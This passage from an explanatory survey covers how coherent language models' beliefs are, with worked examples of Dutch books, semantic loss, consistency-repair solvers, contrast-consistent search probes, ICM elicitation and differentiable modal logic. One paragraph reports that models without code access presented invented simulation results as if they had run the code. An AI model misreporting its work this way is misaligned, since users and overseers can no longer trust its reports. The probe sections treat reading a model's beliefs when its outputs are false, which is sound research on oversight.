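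Nguyen and Salim found more direct evidence in the models' written reasoning. About 43% of the reasoning traces mainly checked the statement against the facts. These traces led to the right answer for 25% of false beliefs, compared with 76% for the other traces. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%, averaged over four positive expressions including "believe" and "think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

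So the models could usually do the task, but had mostly been answering a different question. This is a less serious fault than being unable to represent a false belief, though the difference may not matter to a user who gets the wrong answer. Nguyen and Salim did not test conversations longer than one turn or the strongest closed models, which may behave differently.

### Betting against a model

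Yes-or-no answers don't show how badly two beliefs conflict. Credences, or degrees of belief, allow a finer test, which researchers have applied to language models for several years. Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023) treated the probability a model gave to a missing word as its credence in the completed sentence, and found that these credences were not perfectly coherent.

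Checking every law of probability separately would be tedious, but a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti combines them into one test. Imagine that a bettor may buy or sell bets at the agent's stated credences. A bet on an event costs its credence and pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the bettor money, and so loses the agent money, whatever happens. De Finetti's theorem states:

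> Credences in a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

If the credences fit a probability distribution, every bet priced at those credences has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination with zero expected profit cannot make money in every outcome.

For the other direction, a list of n credences can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each event that does not. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of these outcome points, so they form a solid shape with flat faces. If an agent's list lies outside the shape, a flat surface can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the shape, gives the stakes of a Dutch book. Every outcome lies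 further in that direction than the agent's list does, so the agent loses money whatever happens.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the best Dutch book as a measure of incoherence. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the credences and b₁, …, bₙ the stakes, where a negative stake means selling the bet. In outcome ω, the bettor's profit is

> b₁(E₁(ω) − p₁) + … + bₙ(Eₙ(ω) − pₙ),

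where Eᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in ω and 0 if it does not. The task is to choose stakes that make the smallest profit over all outcomes as large as possible, while the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The answer also has a second meaning. It is the smallest amount d such that the agent could make its credences coherent by changing each of them by no more than d.

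In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges are disjoint and together make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a unit on the wide one:

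- The sale brings in 0.8167/3, and the purchases cost 0.7833/3, which leaves 0.0334/3, or about 0.011.
- If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one of the narrow ranges and pays out a third of a unit on the wide one.
- If it falls outside, nobody pays anything.

The bettor therefore makes about 0.011 per unit staked, whatever the stock does. Raising the two lower credences by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent, giving about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806.

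For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the credences. A robot with credences of 0.9 in "open" and 0.3 in "closed" would lose 0.1 per unit. By this measure, the results for pairs in *Beyond Calibration* correspond to average losses of about 0.03 for Jev, 0.06 for Qwen's written probabilities and 0.15 for its token probabilities.

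### Fifteen forecasters and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. They showed a model each stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. Including all variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

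Every model was incoherent to some degree. Mean profits ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could produce a profit of no more than 0.00005.

Andrews and Sarkar also measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but a large spread was unlikely because daily returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster that ignored the history and always gave the long-run frequencies would score about 0.205 on average. More coherent models were still usually more accurate,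 with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues had also found a positive correlation across models.

Neither result shows that coherence can substitute for accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The correlation may arise because stronger models tend to be better at both. However, researchers can measure coherence before the outcomes are known. When they asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, they found mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008 without waiting for the actual returns.

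Stated beliefs were less consistent when the questions had richer logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about both at once raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Adding events cannot lower the best guaranteed profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. The sets with more closely linked questions still gave higher profits.

Irrelevant remarks had a stronger effect, and some raised the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B a short note from the person requesting the forecast. The profit rose most when the note gave the person's gut feeling as "around 70%" or expressed optimism, but it also rose significantly when the note mentioned a phone battery at 70% or a cup of coffee that morning. A plausible explanation for the notes with numbers, though not for the one about coffee, is that the model's answers move towards 70%. If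 the same note accompanies a question about an event and a question about its complement, both probabilities may move towards 0.7, which raises their sum above 1.

Forecasts should fit together even after a model changes them for a good reason, so such a reason would not excuse these results. The company's name and a news headline, though relevant to the forecast, also raised incoherence. Instructions to start from the past frequencies raised it too, but giving the model those frequencies, already counted, lowered it.

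### One conversation or many

Most of this incoherence disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into a single request. The profit for GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to the level of rounding error. Randomness in the model's output had not been the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same difference with questions about future events, such as whether a film will get a rating of at least 95%. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions, checking whether the models gave probabilities that did not add up to 1, rated an event less probable than another that implied it, or gave different probabilities for equivalent descriptions. Across separate conversations, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model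 and rule. Within one conversation, 10% of the sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of the 30 did for Gemma 4 31B.

These results have two possible interpretations. The model may have no lasting credences and form new ones in each conversation. This would resemble Fagin and Halpern's "society of minds", where each part of the agent is consistent but different parts disagree. Alternatively, the model may have lasting credences that are incoherent, with arithmetic masking the incoherence within a single conversation. Once the model has written 0.7 for an event, it can simply subtract that from 1 to answer for the complement. Coherent answers within a conversation show that the model can apply the rules of probability, which is compatible with both interpretations.

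By contrast, when Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, its average failure on negation stayed at 0.064. Receiving related questions together therefore helps only if the system uses one answer to produce the next.

Paleka and colleagues built that step into the forecaster. Their program asks gpt-4o-mini about a claim and its negation, then adjusts the two probabilities to remove the guaranteed profit. It can repeat the procedure on its own output, but each round requires asking the model more questions. After four rounds, the share of failed negation checks had fallen from 43% to 9%. The share of failed paraphrase checks rose from 27% to 36% before falling to 17%, so enforcing one rule did not automatically enforce another.

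### Coherence over time

An agent's credences can be consistent with each other now and still conflict with how it will update them. Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.6 that a door is open. It is about to check its sensor and considers either reading equally likely. Its credence will be 0.9 if the sensor reads "open" and 0.5 if it reads "closed". The average is 0.7, so the robot can expect its credence to rise even though it has learned nothing yet.

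A bettor who knows the robot's habits can exploit this. She buys a bet on "the door is open" from the robot for 0.6. She also bets 0.2 at even odds, which the robot considers fair, that the reading will be "closed". After the reading, she sells the first bet back for 0.9 if the reading is "open" or 0.5 if it is "closed", gaining 0.3 or losing 0.1 on that bet. With the side bet included, she gains 0.1 either way. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, because the bets take place at different times.

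*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent when its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after an update. Let D be the total variation distance between the two, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference in probability. The paper proves that the guaranteed loss from bets exploiting this gap is at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. In the robot's case D is 0.1, so its guaranteed loss is at most about 9%.

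They also propose the incoherence ratio, a measure that doesn't require knowing outcomes. It compares the predictable part of an update with the part that depends on the new data. The ratio is the square of the average shift divided by the variance of the shifts. The robot's credence shifts by +0.3 or −0.1 with equal probability, so the average shift is 0.1, the variance is 0.04, and the ratio is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. An agent that updates by the rules of probability has a ratio of 0.

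Reason and colleagues applied the measure to statistical and machine-learning models, not to language models. Exact Bayesian methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, gave the most accurate predictions on seven of eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, its ratio was at least ten times that of a simpler method that was generally less accurate. Greater accuracy therefore did not go with greater coherence, as it had across Andrews and Sarkar's forecasters.

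The incoherence also affected decisions. Statisticians have several formulas for choosing which data to collect next, and these give the same answer for any coherent model. For eight approximate models, two of the formulas gave different answers on 26% to 80% of decisions. The harm from these differences depended on the model's accuracy, not on its incoherence ratio. A high ratio is therefore a warning that decisions may be unreliable, but it does not predict how much harm will follow.

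Filbry and colleagues compared language models' updates with Bayes' rule, which sets the new credence in each hypothesis in proportion to the old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. They used two games. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal, and the correct update followed from its own judgements about how likely each answer was for each animal, so the game tested whether its updates were consistent with those judgements. In ProteinWorld, the model had to classify an invented protein from the results of experiments, and it was given all the probabilities it needed to calculate the exact answer.

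Without reasoning, all five models departed from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence. By the end of either game, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions did. Reasoning removed most of this gap. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, models that reasoned were close to the exact answer throughout, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

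A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but without a way to run code, models like it reported invented results as if they had run the simulation. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

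## Training a model to contradict itself less

Adjusting a model's probabilities after it has answered leaves the model unchanged, so the same contradictions can return in the next conversation. Training instead changes the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. A contradiction loss is zero when an axiom holds and grows with the size of the violation. Developers can compute it without knowing which answers are true.

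### From a rule to a loss

The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu, Guy Van den Broeck and others introduced in 2018, turns any rule written in propositional logic into a contradiction loss. Suppose a robot's language model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 when asked whether the door is open, and with probability 0.6 when asked whether it is not open. The rule forbids answering "yes" to both. If the two answers are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its two answers, so the model breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the probabilities of "yes" were 0.9 and 0.1, it would break the rule with probability 0.09.

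| "Open?" | "Not open?" | Allowed? | With 0.9 and 0.6 | With 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| | | Total allowed | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the total allowed probability. It is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78, in the first case and −ln 0.91, or about 0.09, in the second. For a rule α about several questions, where Pᵢ is the probability of "yes" to question i, the formula is

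> L(α) = −log Σ (product of Pᵢ for each "yes" and 1 − Pᵢ for each "no"),

where the sum runs over every combination of answers that satisfies α. The logarithm makes the loss zero when the model is certain to obey the rule, and lets it grow without limit as that probability approaches zero.

In the first case, lowering the 0.6 slightly reduces the loss 1.5 times as much as lowering the 0.9 by the same amount. Training therefore tends to weaken the less confident answer more, whether or not it is true. If the door is closed, the model is likely to keep the wrong answer and lose the correct one.

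The semantic loss also does not measure coherence. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a claim and its negation are coherent but have a loss of 0.09, while 0.3 and 0.1 are incoherent but have a loss of only 0.03. This happens because the loss is computed as if the two answers were independent, which gives a coherent but uncertain model some chance of answering "yes" to both. A stricter rule, that exactly one of the two answers must be "yes", makes this worse. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 then have a loss of 0.69, and only certainty brings the loss to zero. Training on this rule would push a model that rightly has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads toward certainty in heads or tails.

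### Repairing answers with a solver

Before researchers trained language models to contradict themselves less, they mostly repaired the models' answers afterwards. In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers in a memory outside the model. A solver checks these answers against a list of rules and flips some answers to remove conflicts.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with confidence 0.9 when asked whether an albatross is a bird, and "no" with confidence 0.6 when asked whether it is an animal. These answers break the rule "if it is a bird, it is an animal". Flipping either answer would resolve the conflict, and the solver flips the one with the lower confidence. With many answers and rules, it searches for the set of flips and broken rules with the lowest total penalty, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT.

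BeliefBank depended on rules that people supplied. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, uses a second language model to estimate which answers support or contradict each other. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues published in 2023, has the model generate reasons for and against an answer, links them in a graph and runs a solver on it.

Like the semantic loss, a solver favours answers the model is confident in, whether or not they are true. Unlike training, it can guarantee consistency among the answers it processes together. But *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) points out that this guarantee does not hold across separate calls to the solver. The solver also adds computation to every query. In the paper's comparison on the same questions, ConCoRD took 3,669 seconds and a model trained with the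 semantic loss took 2,405.

### Training on facts and rules

Calanzone and colleagues call their trained models LoCo-LMs, short for "logically consistent language models". Adding up every combination of answers would take too long for rules about many facts, so they compile each rule into a circuit of sums and products that gives the same total. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds on their main dataset.

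That dataset came from the BeliefBank project. It has 1,072 training facts about seven entities, such as "an albatross is a bird", each labelled true or false. It also has 12,636 facts about 85 entities for testing, and 2,224 general rules. Calanzone and colleagues held back the labels of training facts that appear only as conclusions of rules, to see whether a model could learn them from the premises.

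Their rule for this purpose includes the known truth value of the premise. If "a daffodil is a flower" is true and implies "a daffodil is mortal", the rule allows only "yes" to both. The loss therefore trains the model to give both answers, much as if someone had labelled the conclusion true. So the method relies on true premises and correct rules, as well as consistency, to reach true conclusions.

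The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. In the table, factuality is the F1 score, which is 1 when the model accepts every true statement and no false ones. The last column covers the rules whose premise the model accepts, and gives the share whose conclusion it also accepts.

| Method | Factuality | Rules respected |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
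| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the available labels | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss with the same labels and the rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary training on 75% of all labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss with 75% of all labels | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ordinary training on the available labels failed because about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The rules helped mainly when labels were scarce, because ordinary training did as well as the semantic loss when it had most of the labels.

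The second experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and compared different rules. These scores are averages over four ways of wording the questions and answers:

| Rules used in training | Factuality | Implications respected | Negations respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

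After training on implication alone, the model got almost all the facts right but gave nearly every claim the same answer as its negation, so training for one axiom can undermine another. Training on both rules gave the best overall consistency, higher than that of an untrained Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, but factuality fell to 0.75. The results of negation training also depended heavily on wording. With "yes" and "no" as the answers, the model trained on negation alone gave opposite answers to every claim and its negation in the test, but its factuality was only 0.44.

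Some of the learning transferred to facts outside the training data. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs, boats and mammals, and tested it on 432 subclasses that should inherit them. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and the share of negations it respected rose from 0.26 to 0.42. But its score for reasoning backwards from a false conclusion to a false premise fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

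A further test on EntailmentBank, a set of science statements linked by inferences, is less informative than its scores suggest, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Every statement in the test is true, and an inference counts as broken only if the model accepts the premises but not the conclusion. The model trained on implication in the second experiment respected 98% of the inferences, compared with 59% to 87% for the original model, depending on the length of the chain. When the possible answers were "yes" and "no", the trained model answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers.

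### A society of simulated authors

Self-training needs no labels or list of rules. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson studied it in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022). They began by asking why a model trained on consistent texts would contradict itself.

Suppose three authors rank Ana, Ben and Cleo from tallest to shortest. The first has Ana, Ben, Cleo; the second Ben, Cleo, Ana; and the third Cleo, Ana, Ben. Two authors believe that Ana is taller than Ben, two that Ben is taller than Cleo, and two that Cleo is taller than Ana. A model that adopts the majority view on each sentence therefore has circular beliefs, even though each author's ranking is consistent. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Betz and Richardson found similarly circular beliefs in the language model XLM-RoBERTa, which placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris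 and Paris north of Warsaw.

Betz and Richardson tested the explanation by simulating 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 objects and wrote texts in an artificial language whose only sentences compare two objects. They trained a small model from scratch on each society's texts, then hid the word "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and took the probability the model gave to that word as its credence. These credences stayed close to the share of authors who held each belief, provided most authors had an opinion. Some models violated transitivity in as many as one in five cases, and models trained on societies whose majority views conflicted more tended to have more violations.

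Self-training then repeated a short loop 600 times:

1. The program collects sentences that the model strongly believes.
2. The model continues them into longer texts, which often contain consequences of the sentences so far.
3. The program keeps well-formed texts to which the model gave a high score.
4. The model trains on sentences from those texts.

In one group of societies, the share of transitivity violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. The violations probably fell because the model sometimes wrote down a consequence of its beliefs that it did not yet believe, and training on that sentence raised the model's credence in it.

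But some of the credences counted as violations are coherent. In the example of the three authors, a credence of two thirds in each sentence is coherent, since anyone who considered the three rankings equally likely would have it. Only the yes-or-no beliefs conflict. Betz and Richardson's measure still counts the credences as a violation because the two lowest add up to more than 1. Some of the drop may therefore reflect firmer credences rather than more coherent ones.

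Their second study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested 60 new models directly against the laws of probability. Self-training reduced violations of the multiplication law, which requires that P(p given q) × P(q) equal P(q given p) × P(p). It also made credences depend less on the order of the sentences they were conditional on. Credences in a claim and its negation already added up to about 1 before self-training, as expected, since both came from the same prediction of a single hidden word. Self-training did not improve the average credence in a conclusion given premises that entail it.

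Betz and Richardson then gave the models a new sentence that contradicted something all the authors had believed. With self-training, the models accepted the sentence and adjusted their other beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, without becoming much less coherent. When they instead trained on the sentence together with their earlier beliefs, transitivity violations more than quadrupled.

It is unclear how far this carries over to today's models. The artificial language has no "and" or "if", and the models were tiny by current standards. The simulated world contains no facts beyond the authors' opinions, so the studies could not show whether more coherent models were more often right. Developers now routinely train models on model-written text, though they usually select it for correct or preferred answers. This has not made the models coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found exploitable forecasts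 from all 15 models they tested, and they too suggest that different training strategies might help.

### A probe that agrees with itself

Consistency can also serve to find a model's beliefs without changing them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read what a model knows even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe on the model's activations and leaves the model's own weights alone. It works as follows:

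1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a number between 0 and 1, the credence that the text is true.

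With a for the credence in the "Yes" text and b for the credence in the "No" text, the loss for each question is

> (a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term is zero when the two credences add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the credences is close to 0.

| a | b | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
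| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so even a perfectly trained probe does not reveal which of its two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by reporting whichever reading was more accurate, which requires knowing some of the answers.

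Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, but CCS stayed above 82%. The other models were mostly unaffected by the misleading examples, so this part of the evidence comes from a single model.

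### Why any feature will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h be any function that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains the letter k and 0 if it does not. Define a probe by

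> a = h and b = 1 − h.

The first term of the loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The second is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss cannot be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to each question is h. A probe that detects the letter k therefore gets as low a loss as one that detects truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of desired answers, some probe gives those answers at exactly the same loss as the original. It replaces a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b wherever the original disagrees with the desired answers. This only changes the sign of a + b − 1, so the square stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues use a slightly corrected second term, the square of the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. This term also stays the same.

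Both proofs work because consistency across negation concerns one question at a time. Swapping "true" and "false" for any single question still satisfies this rule, so 100 questions have 2¹⁰⁰ consistent sets of answers. Rules that link questions, such as implications, would exclude many of these sets, but they would still allow every set that describes a possible world, and only one of those sets describes the actual world.

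The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A simple probe cannot compute every function, and truth might be the easiest consistent feature for it to learn. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

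In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. The probes may not have detected Alice's belief as such, since detecting whether her word matched the proposed answer would have been enough. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, where the probes clearly predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt had her repeat it.

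Without such distractions, CCS made much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction in which activations vary most and ignores consistency. This suggests that the probes had been finding whatever was most prominent, which was sometimes the truth. One could perhaps list the prominent candidates and pick out the model's own beliefs if there were only a few, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals.

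### Letting the labels predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement to consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of claims as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for labels with a high score on

> U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

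Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each claim, the model sees the remaining claims with their labels and assigns a probability to the claim's own label. The measure is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and the constant α sets its weight. The contradictions are simple ones, such as accepting two different answers to the same maths problem.

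The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but is less likely to as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to school maths problems, on answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and on choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The figures are percentages of correct test answers from Llama 3 models. The CCS figures are the best results across all layers of the model.

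| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Helpful and harmless responses | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (labels from individual people) |

They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels for the preferred responses. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

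Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most to these results. When they removed the logical consistency rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The rules were essential on the helpfulness task, because without them the search almost always gave every claim the same label, which makes labels easy to predict. The rules mainly exclude this trivial solution, while the information about which claims are true comes from what the model had already learned.

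ICM therefore works only for concepts the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have inferred this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of this dependence. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability the model gives them. They prove that, among methods that favour answers a model can describe briefly, the best guarantee of accuracy comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generated the data. A pretrained model is usually the closest one available. The theorem assumes some correct labels, and they only conjecture about when the method works without any.

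Their definition also differs from mutual predictability in how it treats false but consistent beliefs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to two claims both being true and 0.2 to both being false. Each claim's label then makes the other's certain, so "both true" and "both false" score equally well on mutual predictability, while "both true" has the higher joint probability. Maximising joint probability helps if the model initially gives more probability to the truth, but if the model gives more to a false theory, it will select that theory.

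A model can also have several coherent points of view. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to the values of different groups. With Llama 3.1 70B, the labels ICM produced worked as well as correct ones on all four datasets, while labels that were equally accurate but less coherent worked less well. On one dataset of international opinions, the method greatly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. Since these groups disagree with one another, coherence cannot determine which group's answers the model gives, so the description of the group in the prompt has to do that.

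The same flexibility is a risk with questions of fact. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that people cannot detect and that are more prominent to the model than truth. It extends the tests that Farquhar and colleagues ran on CCS to a wider range of methods, using maths problems with distracting features and texts that one could sort in several ways. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model has understood a concept as intended, which requires evidence beyond the model's own answers.

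## Learning which possibilities an agent considers open

The training methods described so far change a model's answers or the labels it gives to claims. They don't change the accessibility relation, the part of a Kripke model that determines what an agent believes once the facts at each world are fixed. Logicians usually write this relation by hand, which is easy for one robot and one door but not for a fleet of robots with unknown faults. People can observe what the robots report, and a program can search for a relation that fits those reports.

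*Connectionist modal logic* (d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2007) combined modal logic with neural networks, but the designer still had to supply the accessibility relation, which specifies the possibilities an agent considers open. *Modal Logical Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2025) introduced a framework in which a network can learn this relation. Sulc and Naddour later revised the framework, now called Modal Logic Neural Networks (MLNNs). The tutorial *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) applies it to six cases, from warehouse robots to language models that review code.

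### Degrees of access

In an MLNN, a sentence has a truth value from 0 to 1 at each world. The relation is a matrix A, where A[w, v] is the degree to which an agent at w leaves v open. Two rules from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz give the truth values of compound sentences:

- ¬p has the value 1 − p.
- p → q has the value min(1, 1 − p + q).

An implication is fully true when its conclusion is at least as true as its premise. Otherwise it loses the difference.

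An agent believes p when every accessible world makes p true. In other words, "if v is accessible, then p is true at v" must hold for every v. Since a claim about every world is only as true as its worst case, the value of the belief is

> Bp(w) = the minimum over all worlds v of min(1, 1 − A[w, v] + p(v)).

If every number is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary rule for belief.

Training uses gradients, which show how much the loss would respond to a small change in each number. An ordinary minimum responds only to its smallest value, so MLNNs replace it with a smooth minimum:

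> −τ log Σ exp(−xᵢ/τ).

The temperature τ sets how smooth the soft minimum is. For n values, the soft minimum is below the true minimum by at most τ log n. With 70 worlds and τ = 0.1, the gap can reach 0.42, so a belief that is fully true might score only 0.58. Sulc therefore lowers τ during training. A weighted average that favours the smallest values is never below the true minimum, so it gives an upper bound. The two estimates form an interval [L, U] around the exact value.

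### What a contradiction costs

To train an MLNN, the designer asserts that certain sentences are true. Each assertion costs the distance between the sentence's value and 1. For an implication φ → ψ, that distance is

> 1 − min(1, 1 − φ + ψ) = max(0, φ − ψ) = ReLU(φ − ψ).

If ψ is at least as large as φ, the minimum is 1 and the loss is 0. If ψ is smaller, the minimum is 1 − φ + ψ and the loss is φ − ψ. ReLU is the usual name in machine learning for the function that replaces negative numbers with 0.

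Intervals allow a second kind of contradiction. Suppose one source implies that "the door is open" is at least 0.8 true, and another that it is at most 0.3 true. Then the lower bound L is 0.8 and the upper bound U is 0.3, and no number satisfies both. The loss is ReLU(L − U), here 0.5, and it is positive exactly when the interval is empty. Asserting a sentence raises its L to 1, so the loss becomes 1 − U.

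Axiom D says that Bd implies ¬B¬d. Let d be "the door is open". If belief in d has the value 0.9 and belief in ¬d has the value 0.6, the penalty is ReLU(0.9 − (1 − 0.6)) = 0.5. The penalty is zero for the values 0.9 and 0.1, and for 0.5 and 0.5. The semantic loss penalised the last two pairs.

The same loss can be used to learn a relation. Suppose the robot is at w, where the door is closed, and reports that it believes the door is open. Training starts with A[w, v] = 0.9 and A[w, w] = 0.6.

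1. At v the door is open, so the value is min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 1) = 1.
2. At w the door is closed, so the value is 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4.
3. The minimum is 0.4, so Bd(w) = 0.4, and asserting the robot's report costs 0.6.
4. This cost equals A[w, w], so gradient descent lowers that entry. One step of size 0.5 takes it from 0.6 to 0.1, which raises Bd(w) to 0.9 and cuts the cost to 0.1.

The robot now considers v almost the only possible world, as in the original door model. Training could reach this result only by changing the relation, because the facts were fixed. If the facts had not been fixed, training might have lowered the loss by changing w so that the door was open there.

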